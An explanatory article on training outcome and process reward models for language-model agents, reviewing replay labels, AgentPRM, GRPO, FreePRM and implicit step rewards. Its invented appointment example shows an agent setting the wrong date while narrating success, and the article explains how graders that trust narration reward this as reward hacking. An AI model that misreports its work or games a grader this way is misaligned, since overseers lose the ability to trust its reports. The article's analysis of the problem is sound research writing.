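# Training reward models for AI agents from final results and the agents' own accounts of their steps

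## What an agent's run contains and how it is labelled

A language-model agent is a language model connected to other software, such as a browser, a calendar or a command line, so that some of the text it writes triggers actions. The agent receives a task, issues a command, gets a response, and repeats this until it stops or runs out of turns. Developers improve agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, a procedure scores the attempts, and an update to the model makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

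A score can cover a whole attempt or a single turn within it. When no program can compute the score directly, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict it. An outcome reward model predicts whether the whole attempt succeeded, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each turn. Both learn from labels. For a school mathematics problem, a program can produce the label by comparing the answer string with the known answer. For an agent that has spent forty turns inside a company's systems, the label may come from a check of the final state, another model's opinion, or the agent's own account of what it did, and these sources can conflict.

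### The records in a run

A run is everything from the moment the agent gets its task until it stops; papers usually say "trajectory". One turn of it is a step: what the agent saw, what it wrote, and the action it took. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, train PRMs for agents that shop on a simulated website or play simple text games, and they write a run as

$$\tau = (u, o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, o_T, a_T),$$

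where $u$ is the instruction, each $o$ an observation and each $a$ an action. The notation has no separate symbol for the agent's commentary on its own work. In practice a model's output at each turn often mixes commentary with a command, and the software executes only the command.

Separating an agent's narration from the rest of its run is useful. Narration is text the agent writes about its own plan, reasoning, progress or results. Observations are what the environment showed the agent, such as page text, tool responses and error messages. The surrounding software, not the agent, writes the action log, which records commands and responses.

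Here is an invented example. An agent must move a customer's appointment to 14 May and email her the date.

| Step | Observation | Narration | Action log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task | "I'll open the calendar." | Open calendar; response: the appointment on its old date |
| 2 | The appointment on its old date | "Moved to 14 May." | Set date to 15 May; response: "saved" |
| 3 | "Saved" | "Now I'll email her the date." | Send email with the text "14 May"; response: "sent" |
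| 4 | "Sent" | "Done. The appointment is on 14 May and the customer knows." | End of run |

Someone who reads only the narration would think the run succeeded without problems, but the log shows the wrong date at step 2. What follows applies whether the agent made a mistake or meant to deceive.

The log is good evidence of which commands the agent sent and what came back, but not of whether the text inside a command is true. For example, the log records the wording of an email the agent sent, but the agent wrote that wording itself.

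### Labels for runs and for steps

A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded, and its result is the run's outcome label, usually 1 or 0. A grader that reads the calendar finds 15 May and fails the run, but one that searches the email for "14 May" passes it. That pass is a false acceptance, and it happens because the grader relies on what the agent wrote. The calendar grader would also wrongly pass a run that set 14 May correctly but emailed the customer "15 May", so a sound grader for this task would have to check both the calendar and the email.

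A step label is a score or verdict for one step. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains a checker of mathematical proofs, such labels mostly come from human annotators or from the outcomes of sampled continuations. The continuation method restarts the run from a given step several times, and the share of these continuations that end well is a replay estimate.

The training itself is standard. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write a PRM's score for step $t$ as

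$$r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})),$$

where $x$ is the task, $s_{1:t}$ the steps so far, $f_\theta$ the model's raw output, and $\sigma$ the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a label $y_t$ of 0 or 1, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$L = -y_t \log r_t - (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t).$$

Suppose a human gives step 2 the label 0. A PRM that scored the step 0.9 has a loss of about 2.30, and one that scored it 0.1 has a loss of about 0.11. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this loss across many examples. An outcome reward model uses the same formula, with the outcome label in place of $y_t$.

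Outcome reward models and process reward models (PRMs) can differ only in their labels. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the first experiment to compare them at length, used the same architecture and loss for both and trained them to predict "correct" or "incorrect" after every step of a written solution. The outcome model's label for every step was whether the final answer was right, while the PRM's label for each step was a human verdict on whether the steps up to that point were right.

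The meaning of the score therefore depends entirely on the labels. Cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals the share of 1s among cases that look alike to the model, whether or not those 1s are correct. An outcome reward model trained on the email grader's labels should learn to give the appointment run a score near 1, which would match the label even though the label is wrong.

### What a good mark for a step can mean

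A high step label can mean that the step is valid, that the agent is likely to succeed from there, or that the task has advanced. Papers use all three meanings, and the label for step 2 of the appointment run depends on which one is used. Suppose the agent usually rereads the calendar before finishing and corrects any wrong date it finds. Suppose also that it succeeds in 90% of the runs that continue from step 1 and 70% of those that continue from a calendar with the wrong date.

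Three different labels for step 2 are defensible. Judged on validity, the step is wrong, because the task called for 14 May and the agent set 15 May. Judged as a forecast, it scores 0.7, and a labeller who rounds at one half would mark it good. This run went on to fail, but that does not refute the forecast, which averages over many continuations. Judged on progress, the step is a setback that scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, because it left the agent worse placed than before.

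Xi and colleagues define the last two meanings exactly. Promise is the expected final reward after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, written $Q(s_t,a_t)$. Progress is the advantage, $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$, where $V(s_t)$ is the expected final reward before the action is chosen. In their setting, reward arrives only at the end and the environment is deterministic, so progress reduces to the difference between successive promise values, $Q(s_t,a_t) - Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$. They train their model on both terms with squared error instead of cross-entropy because the targets are estimated quantities, not yes-or-no labels.

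In the AgentPRM experiments, the second term seems to matter a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. The scores guided a beam search, which at each step tries several actions for each surviving partial run and keeps the best-scoring ones. With a 3-billion-parameter model and the widest search tested, the search reached 54.5 on WebShop, the simulated shop, when guided by promise alone and 76.0 when guided by AgentPRM. On BabyAI, a set of grid-world instructions, the figures were 89.1 and 89.8.

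"Advance" can also be read more loosely. A checklist grader might count how many of the task's demands the agent has met. It would then count step 3 as an advance because the agent sent an email containing "14 May", even though the email misinformed the customer. A score based on apparent closeness to the goal can make the opposite error and penalize a necessary step. In an example from Xi and colleagues, an agent that must post a comment first has to leave the page to log in, which would lower a score based on nearness to the comment box.

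A step's validity is no simpler to judge when the agent uses tools. *PRO-Step* (2026), which scores the steps of models that look up documents while they reason, requires two checks of each step, one on its logic and one on whether the retrieved passages support it. The email in step 3 of the appointment run passes the first check because it follows from the narration "Moved to 14 May", but fails the second because the calendar contradicts it.

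Human labelling instructions often blend these meanings. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake in a solution, which could be a step that expresses incorrect information (a matter of validity) or one that makes the correct solution unreachable unless it is undone (a matter of prospects). That step and every later one received the label "incorrect". Applied to an agent, this rule would label a fifth step incorrect even if it reopened the calendar and corrected the date. The rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), a PRM for several subject areas, instead allows a step to be GOOD because it corrects an earlier error. A sensible attempt that turns out to be unproductive is also GOOD, while a true but redundant step is only OK. The rubric marks a step BAD if checking it would take extensive effort, so a BAD label may mean only that the step was hard to check.

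### From scores to a changed policy

The simplest way to use a score is to sample many runs and keep the one with the highest score, which leaves the policy unchanged. To train the policy, a developer can then fine-tune it on the selected runs. Uesato and colleagues did this in rounds, a procedure known as expert iteration. In one version they sampled 96 solutions per problem and filtered them by final answer. In another they used the outcome reward model to select among the full solutions, and in a third they used the process reward model to select among 96 candidates for each next step.

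A now common alternative is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematics model. Older methods such as PPO train an additional network to predict how well the policy ought to do, and judge each attempt against that prediction. GRPO, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, does without that network and compares an attempt with its peers on the same prompt. The policy makes $G$ attempts at one task, each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

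$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of attempt $i$ receives this same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and the original version also penalizes drift from a reference model.

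This example uses four runs of the appointment task. Run A is the one in the table. In runs B and C the agent does everything correctly, and in run D it gives up after opening the calendar.

| Run | Calendar grader | Advantage | Email grader | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sets 15 May, emails "14 May") | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B (correct) | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| C (correct) | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
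| D (gives up) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.73 |

With the email grader, run A receives the same push as the two correct runs, and that push also reinforces its false narration. An agent can then raise its score by learning to write "14 May" whatever the calendar shows. This is a small case of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure. The calendar grader pushes run A down, as it should, but it pushes down the good first step as hard as the wrong second one. Runs B and C also open the calendar and push that step back up, so much of the unfairness may cancel out over many runs. If all four runs get the same reward, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

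Scoring each step is meant to assign credit more precisely than scoring only the final result. In the step-level version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a PRM scores every step, the scores are normalised across all steps in the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. Suppose the normalised scores for the four steps of run A are +1, −1.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Step 2 then has an advantage of −2.5, the lowest in the run, as it should. But step 1 gets −1.5 despite its good score, because its advantage includes the scores of all later steps.

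Passing later scores back to earlier steps weakens one argument for step-level feedback. Uesato and colleagues argue that judging actions one by one removes an incentive to tamper, because an agent that gains nothing now from influencing its future ratings has no reason to learn to do so. This holds if each action is trained only on its own score. If later scores also count toward earlier steps, the agent is rewarded for early actions that make later steps look better.

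In the DeepSeekMath experiments, training a 1.3-billion-parameter model with step scores gave better results on two mathematics benchmarks than training it with outcome scores. The main 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 144,000 questions, with 64 attempts at each, and reached 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 51.7% on the harder MATH set. Reinforcement learning made correct answers more frequent among a model's samples but did not increase the share of problems with at least one correct sample, which is consistent with a method that ranks answers the model already produces.

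Outcome scores are still the norm, including in work on models that call tools. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most training pipelines with automatically checkable answers use only outcome scores. Its own method adds step scores to GRPO but keeps final correctness as the dominant signal. In *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which studies models that call tools, a rule-based verifier gives each run a single reward.

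### Origins in mathematics

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 model-written solutions to GSM8K problems, a small number by later standards. They counted both wrong final answers and trace errors, which are solutions with a correct final answer but at least one wrong step. In one such solution, the model reached the correct number of face masks using the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". A model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone got 23.5% of the answers wrong, nearly matching the 22.3% for a model that imitated human-written solutions. However, its trace error rate was 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for the imitation model.

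Using a reward model to pick the best of 96 samples cut trace errors sharply, and the kind of reward model made little difference. For the imitation-trained policy, trace error fell to 4.4% with the outcome reward model and 3.5% with the process reward model (PRM). That gap is much smaller than the disagreement between raters, whose figures for the PRM alone ranged from 0.5% to 6.5%. The outcome reward model's predictions also agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to spot a bad step than to work out the answer, and they warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

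In 2023, Lightman and colleagues compared supervision of steps with supervision of outcomes on MATH. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 human judgements of single steps, and Zheng and colleagues treat it as the representative case of human annotation. The model trained on step labels solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems, and supervision of steps clearly beat supervision of outcomes. This result favours step labels more strongly than the 2022 study did, but the two do not really conflict, because the 2023 study used harder problems and about eighty times as many labels. The comparison does not show which of these two changes made the difference.

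### Why agents are harder to label

Whether an agent's action was a mistake often depends on what happens next, whereas an incorrect line of algebra is incorrect whatever follows it. Xi and colleagues give the example of a web agent that clicks the wrong button, lands on the wrong page, and presses "back". The click was a poor choice, but it added only one extra step and did no damage. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from how the run turns out.

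Final results are a weaker guide to the quality of individual steps here than in mathematics. Uesato and colleagues expected this, noting that in other domains undesirable behaviour can help to earn a high rating, as when manipulating users raises the satisfaction they report. The appointment run contains a wrong step but still passes if the grader looks at the email. The 2022 outcome reward model came to judge steps well, but there is no reason to expect the same of a model trained on labels from such a grader.

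Some actions cannot be undone. The agent can correct the calendar at any time, but it cannot unsend the email. It can only send another, and by then the customer may have booked the day off. A label that records only whether the task can still succeed misses that harm. Irreversible actions also make labels harder to produce. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) observes that the agents most in need of step-level evaluation are the ones for which a PRM is least feasible to build. Step 3 helps show why, since replaying it ten times to see how often the run recovers would send the customer ten emails, unless the developer first builds a working copy of the calendar and the mailbox.

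## Turning final results into scores for single steps

A program that reads the calendar can grade a finished run quickly, but it returns only one score for the whole run. Developers who want a score for every step usually derive it from that final score, because having people score each step is slow and expensive. The most direct method is the replay estimate, which scores a step by the share of new continuations from it that succeed.

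### One run scored with two graders

Suppose a developer has built a working copy of the calendar and the mailbox. The developer restarts the agent eight times from the beginning of the appointment run and eight times after each of the run's four steps, then grades every final result. This agent seldom rereads the calendar, so it recovers from a wrong date less often than the agent in the earlier example. All the counts are invented.

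| Restart point | Calendar grader: successes out of 8 | Step score | Email grader: successes out of 8 | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 5 | | 6 | |
| After step 1 (opens calendar) | 6 | +0.125 | 7 | +0.125 |
| After step 2 (sets 15 May) | 2 | −0.5 | 7 | 0 |
| After step 3 (emails "14 May") | 1 | −0.125 | 8 | +0.125 |
| After step 4 (stops) | 0 | −0.125 | 8 | 0 |

A step's score is the change in the share of successes, which Xi and colleagues call progress. Under the calendar grader, the wrong date scores −0.5, a much larger change than any other step produces. The four scores add up to −0.625, which is the final result of 0 minus the starting share of 0.625.

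Eight replays give only a rough estimate. The difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of about 0.2 here, so the −0.5 probably reflects a real setback, but the +0.125 for opening the calendar could easily be negative if the replays were repeated.

With the email grader, the wrong date scores 0 because the agent goes on to write "14 May" anyway, and the email that misinforms the customer scores +0.125. More replays would not fix this, because they would only measure more precisely how often the agent satisfies a grader that doesn't check the calendar.

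### AgentPRM's training loop

In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) bases a training procedure called AgentPRM on such estimates. Xi and colleagues later gave the same name to a different method. Choudhury's agent plays ALFWorld, a text game set in simulated homes. Given a goal such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, the agent types commands like "go to shelf 1" for at most 30 turns. The training set has 3,257 games. The policy and the PRM both start from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and the policy first learns to imitate example runs.

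Each round of the loop has three stages. First, the current policy plays 10,000 runs, with several attempts at each game. The software files every run under each pair of state $s$ and action $a$ that occurs in it, where the state is the whole history up to that turn. The label for an action is the average reward of the runs that pass through it:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{|G(s,a)|}\sum_{\tau \in G(s,a)}\;\sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t} r_k.$$

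Here $G(s,a)$ is the set of runs filed under that pair, $r_k$ is the reward at turn $k$ (normally zero until the end), and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

The "continuations" in this stage are the remainders of complete runs that happened to begin identically, not new runs started from a rewound game. This works well for opening moves, which many runs share. But once a run takes an action that no other run took, $G(s,a)$ contains only that run, and the label is its own discounted result. This seems to happen often. When Choudhury tried training the PRM on pairs of actions taken from the same state, the method had to discard every state visited only once, and far fewer states remained.

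In the second stage, the PRM learns to predict $\hat{Q}$ with the usual cross-entropy loss, using the fraction in place of a label of 0 or 1. In the third, reinforcement learning trains the policy against the PRM:

$$\pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{i-1}\right).$$

The last term is a penalty that grows as the new policy's probabilities move away from the previous policy's. It is needed because the PRM was trained only on runs by the previous policy and may misjudge unfamiliar behaviour. In practice, the policy writes two candidate turns, the PRM ranks them, and the update favours the higher-ranked one. An action in this setup includes both the written reasoning and the command, so the PRM ranks both. The new policy then generates new runs, and the process repeats.

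| Policy | Success on its own | Success when the PRM picks from 16 candidates each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

These figures come from games outside the training distribution. The paper gives the number of games as both 134 and 136, but the percentages fit 134. The average run also shortened from 14.9 to 12.7 actions. GPT-4o reached 65.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 76.1% with the same prompt and no training on the game.

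The improvement over three rounds is large, though the last round added only three games. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on the same runs using only their final results, so it shows that the loop works but not how much of the gain comes from scoring steps.

Noise in the labels caused problems in training. In one test with a PRM trained on 10,000 runs, the success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70% while the PRM's scores kept rising. Training several PRMs on different parts of the data did not reveal the problem, because all their scores rose together. In another test, a policy's success rate fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Training became much steadier when Choudhury mixed the labels half and half with estimates from 70,000 runs of a fixed reference policy, and the success rate reached 82%.

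### Labels without restarts, and labels from three replays

Xi and colleagues also avoid restarts. They sample 16 complete runs per task and let the PRM's current predictions stand in for what replays would have measured. If the PRM predicts 0.75 after one step and 0.25 after the next, the drop counts against the second step. A step's label is the prediction before it, plus the change it brings, plus all later changes, each shrunk by a factor $\lambda = 0.95$ for every step of distance. Without discounting, this works out as

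$$\hat{Q}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\lambda^k M_{t+k} + \lambda^K r,$$

where $M_{t+k}$ is the PRM's prediction after step $t+k$, $K$ is the number of steps left and $r$ is the run's final result.

The formula gives the final result a heavy weight. WebShop allows six steps, so the final result has a weight of at least 77% ($0.95^5$) in even the first step's label. BabyAI allows twenty steps, so the weight can fall to 38%. If the predictions equaled the replay estimates under the calendar grader, opening the calendar in the appointment run would get a label of 0.055, although 6 of 8 replays from that point succeeded. The step's score recovers only because other runs also open the calendar and then succeed.

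The method still beat replays in their experiments. The replay version used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. In the widest beam search, it scored 70.5 on WebShop and 88.3 on BabyAI, while the method scored 76.0 and 89.8. The BabyAI gap is small for a test of 90 tasks. The replay version was also at a disadvantage because it labelled a step 1 if any of its 16 replays succeeded, so a step with one success got the same label as a step with sixteen.

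*AgentPro* (Deng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same any-success rule with three replays. Its published algorithm takes one run, samples up to three continuations from each step, and stops at the first success. The paper calls this Monte Carlo tree search, but that method normally grows a tree of alternatives and spends more effort on promising branches. In the paper's illustration, an agent looking for a mug opens a drawer and finds only a CD. The step counts as good because two of the three continuations succeed.

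A rule like this gets more lenient as replays increase. If a continuation succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $m$ succeeds is $1-(1-p)^m$. For the wrong date in the appointment run, with $p$ at 0.25, that chance is 58% with three replays, 90% with eight and 99% with sixteen. Extra replays also make it more likely that a good step gets credit when a weak agent often fails to follow it up. This benefit may have mattered more than the added leniency for AgentPro. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, its accuracy rose from 32% with one replay to 39% with three and 42% with seven, then stopped rising.

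After training the PRM, Deng and colleagues average its signed verdicts over each run, pick the best of four runs per task, and fine-tune the agent on those. They do this for five rounds without changing the PRM. An 8-billion-parameter agent reached 40.9% on ALFWorld and 52.7% on WebShop, compared with 34.1% and 40.7% for the best baselines. Those baselines use prompting or collected experience without updating the model, so the gains combine the effects of fine-tuning and step labels.

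### Wrong steps that end well

The main objection to all these labels is that a wrong step can still lead to a right result. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in mathematics. They trained PRMs on 860,000 solutions labelled by replays, on the same solutions labelled by a 72-billion-parameter language model acting as judge, and on 264,000 solutions with human labels.

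They then tested the PRMs in two ways. In the first test, a PRM picks the best of eight solutions to a problem and is scored only on whether the final answer is correct. In the second, ProcessBench, it must find the first wrong step in a solution or judge that there is none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the PRM's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without errors.

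| Source of labels | Best of eight, average | ProcessBench, average | Easy part (GSM8K) | Hard part (Omni-MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replays | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Judge | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Humans | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The order of the three PRMs reverses between the two tests. Replays score highest when the test measures right answers and lowest when it measures how well the PRM finds where the reasoning failed. The first column is weak evidence in any case, because a simple majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2, above all three PRMs.

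The results differ by difficulty. On grade-school problems, the replay-trained PRM located errors better than the one trained on human labels. This fits the 2022 result of Uesato and colleagues, whose outcome reward model also learned to judge steps well on GSM8K. On Omni-MATH, the replay-trained PRM did badly on both flawed and sound solutions. It found the first error in only 12.1% of the flawed ones and recognized only 54.4% of the sound ones, compared with 95.4% for the judge-trained PRM. This is probably because the model producing the continuations often fails on hard problems even from a correct step, so correct steps get bad labels. The objection therefore accounts for only one of the two failures.

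Zhang and colleagues argue that replays measure the wrong quantity, because they estimate future success, while a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct. This argument is weaker for agents. A score of 0.25 for the wrong calendar date is an accurate forecast if the agent fixes the date a quarter of the time, and a developer who wants more successful runs may need nothing else. Using the forecast as a score becomes a serious problem when the developer also uses it to find mistakes, or when a mistake does harm before the agent fixes it.

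To fix this, they keep a solution only if the replays and the judge agree on where the first error is, which left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these did far better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the replay labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Most of the improvement could therefore come from the judge, with the replays mainly reducing the amount of data needed.

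The filter's result for the appointment run depends on who is judging and what they read. A judge that reads the action log puts the first error at step 2. Any-success labels under the calendar grader put it at step 4, the first point from which no replay succeeds, so the filter would discard the run. With a cut-off at one half, the labels would also put the error at step 2, and the filter would keep the run. Agreement helps only when the two sources make different mistakes. The dangerous case is the email grader paired with a judge that reads only narration, because neither finds any error and the run enters the training data with four steps labelled good.

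### The price of going back

Replays take a lot of computing even when nothing can go wrong. Eight continuations from every step of a 30-step run, each lasting to the turn limit, require 3,480 further agent turns to produce 30 labels. *SCAN* (2025), which tries to clean up replay labels in mathematics, names the amount of computing and the high share of wrong labels as the two main problems with the approach. Looking only for the first error reduces the computing. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier method, OmegaPRM, does this by binary search, replaying from the middle of the run and then from the middle of whichever half must contain the error. A 30-step run then needs five checks instead of 30. But the search assumes that a run cannot recover after its first error, which is false when an agent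 repairs its own calendar entry.

For a mathematics problem, restarting from step 3 means giving the model the first three steps as text. Restarting an agent also requires restoring its environment, including the calendar, the mailbox, the login session and perhaps the clock. A developer can save a snapshot of the environment at every step, or start afresh and rerun the recorded commands, which works only if the environment responds the same way each time. Neither method can undo another person's reply. ALFWorld, WebShop, BabyAI and TextCraft (a crafting game that Xi and colleagues also used) are all simulators, so the successes above come from environments that are unusually easy to restore.

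Even without restarts, fresh runs take time because the environment has to respond at every turn. Choudhury suggests training the agent to predict the consequences of its actions and to plan with those predictions, which would reduce the number of real interactions. Replays inside such a model would be quick and harmless, but they would rely on predicted observations. If the model wrongly predicted "saved, 14 May", every continuation would be based on that error.

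### Copying the result to every step

The easiest way to label a step is to copy the run's final result, as Uesato and colleagues did for their outcome reward model. Agents open the calendar in both successful and failed runs, so a PRM trained on the copied labels should score that step near the share of such runs that succeed, which is what replays are meant to estimate. Unlike replaying, copying gives only one sample per step, so the PRM has to average across steps that look similar.

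Experiments with agents suggest that this averaging does not always work. Xi and colleagues trained a model on copied results and used it to guide search by promise alone. It scored only 54.5 on WebShop, while an outcome reward model scored 57.0 with the same 3-billion-parameter model. The two were also close on TextCraft, at 44.3 and 43.3, while Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM scored 56.7.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, add a correction for the wrong copies. Their PRM divides its prediction for each step among three options: right ($p^r$), wrong ($p^w$) and a neutral "buffer" ($p^b$), which together make 1. The loss for step $t$ is

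$$L_t = -\alpha_t \log\left(q_t + \beta_t\, p_t^b\right).$$

Here $q_t$ is the probability the PRM assigned to the copied label, so it equals $p_t^r$ if the run succeeded and $p_t^w$ if it failed. The random switch $\beta_t$ is 1 with probability $p_t^b$ and otherwise 0, and $\alpha_t$ is a weight.

In the appointment run, the calendar grader's failing result gives step 1 the label 0, although the step was fine. Suppose the PRM assigns probabilities of 0.5 to right, 0.1 to wrong and 0.4 to the buffer. With the switch off, the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30. With it on, the buffer's 0.4 is added to the 0.1 for wrong, and the loss falls to −log 0.5, or 0.69, so the bad label has less effect on the PRM. The switch has to be random because if the buffer always counted, the PRM would put all its probability there and learn nothing. The last step gets no buffer and a higher weight because its label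 is the most trustworthy.

Sun and colleagues trained a PRM on the problems in Math-Shepherd, a public mathematics dataset, without using its replay labels for the steps. Their PRM scored 53.0 on ProcessBench. A PRM from the same model family trained on those labels scored 28.9, and one trained on human labels scored 56.5. A 14-billion-parameter language model asked to judge the steps without special training scored 52.2, so their smaller model roughly matched a mid-sized judge.

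The buffer explains less of this than the method's name, "buffer probability", might suggest. In tests with a fifth of the data, adding the random switch raised the PRM's score from 28.5 to 34.3, and adding the extra weight as well raised it to 49.1. The score did not rise steadily with more data. It fell from 49.1 with 20% of the data to 41.7 with 40%, and reached 53.0 only with all of it. All these tests used mathematics problems. The correction deals with good steps in failed runs and bad steps in successful ones, but not with a grader that is wrong about the run. If the email grader wrongly passes the appointment run, the most confident wrong label goes to the heavily weighted last step, "Done. The appointment is on 14 May".

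### Step rewards from preferences between runs

Another route avoids step labels altogether. It trains a language model to prefer successful runs to failed ones and then reads a reward for each step off the change in its probabilities. For action $a_t$ after history $h_t$, this implicit step reward is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, and $\beta$ sets the scale. If training raises an action's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the reward is 0.1 × log 1.5, or 0.041. A fall from 0.3 to 0.2 gives −0.041.

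The formula follows from an assumption about whole runs. Suppose each run $\tau$ has some true worth $R(\tau)$, and that the chance of a grader preferring run $\tau^+$ to run $\tau^-$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \sigma\left(R(\tau^+) - R(\tau^-)\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. Now let the trained model express a run's worth as $\hat{R}(\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}$. Putting this into the formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the training loss

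$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\hat{R}(\tau^+) - \hat{R}(\tau^-)\right).$$

If there are enough comparisons and the environment has no randomness, minimizing the loss makes $\hat{R}$ match $R$ up to a constant for each task. The constant does not matter because both runs in a pair attempt the same task.

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses. The responses are equally likely under both models, so they cancel in the ratio. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum:

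$$\hat{R}(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

A model that has only ever compared whole runs thus yields a number for every step.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use implicit rewards during training. Their method is meant to work for open-ended conversation, where two runs rarely share a state and grouping runs as Choudhury does fails. At each training step, the current policy produces a batch of runs, and a grader sorts them into better and worse. The PRM is updated once on the resulting pairs, then assigns implicit rewards using the previous version of the policy as the reference. Each action's advantage is the sum of a run-level part from the final result, as in GRPO, and a step-level part from its implicit reward, normalized over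 all steps in the group.

They tested the method on WebShop, on a visual box-pushing puzzle, and on SOTOPIA, where agents with private goals role-play social situations. On SOTOPIA, goal completion rose by up to 14% when the agent talked to a copy of itself and by up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. No program can verify success in such conversations, so the comparisons came from a model's scores, and the step rewards can only reflect that model's judgment.

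The four runs of the appointment task from the GRPO example show how this happens. The calendar grader ranks the correct runs B and C above A and D, so training lowers the probability the PRM gives to setting 15 May. The email grader ranks A, B and C above D, the run that gave up. No comparison contrasts the wrong date with the right one, so training raises the probability of both. The reward also covers the agent's narration, because Liu and colleagues count the reasoning as part of the action, so "Moved to 14 May" is rewarded along with the command that set the wrong date.

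Each comparison also constrains only the sums over two runs, so with limited data, how a sum is divided among the steps depends largely on how the model generalizes. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) attribute poor results in mathematics to this ambiguity. They used several kinds of reward model to guide a 7-billion-parameter solver's beam search on MATH problems. At the widest setting, accuracy was 52.6% with implicit step rewards, 60.7% with an ordinary outcome reward model, and 64.1% with their own method. They rebuilt every baseline on the same base model and training data, so differences in those cannot explain the eight-point gap between implicit rewards and the outcome model.

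### Reading scores off models that already exist

Developers routinely train language models with reinforcement learning before release, and for some open models they publish the versions from before and after this training. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* scores each step by the log ratio of the probabilities the two versions assign to it. This score, called progress advantage, requires no further training.

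The derivation above does not quite cover this use. Agents work in environments with chance in them, such as users who may answer one way or another, and no policy can raise the probability of a lucky answer. The ratio then no longer equals the reward. It does still equal an advantage, meaning the amount by which an action beats the policy's usual prospects at that point. To see why, take the objective in Choudhury's third stage and solve it for one state, writing $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the policy that the penalty refers to. The best policy is

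$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $V(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Chance events are already averaged inside $Q$, so they cause no trouble.

This advantage is defined by whatever the developer rewarded during training, which may differ from the task at hand. If that training rewarded confident reports of success, the ratio will probably be high for such reports on any task.

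Progress advantage was still a useful signal in the tests. With Qwen3.5-9B as the agent and eight runs per task, choosing a run by progress advantage gave an average success rate of 62.1% over four benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for a random choice and 67.5% for a perfect one. Most of the benefit came from WebShop and an airline customer-service simulation. On the other two benchmarks, a single run without random sampling did as well or better.

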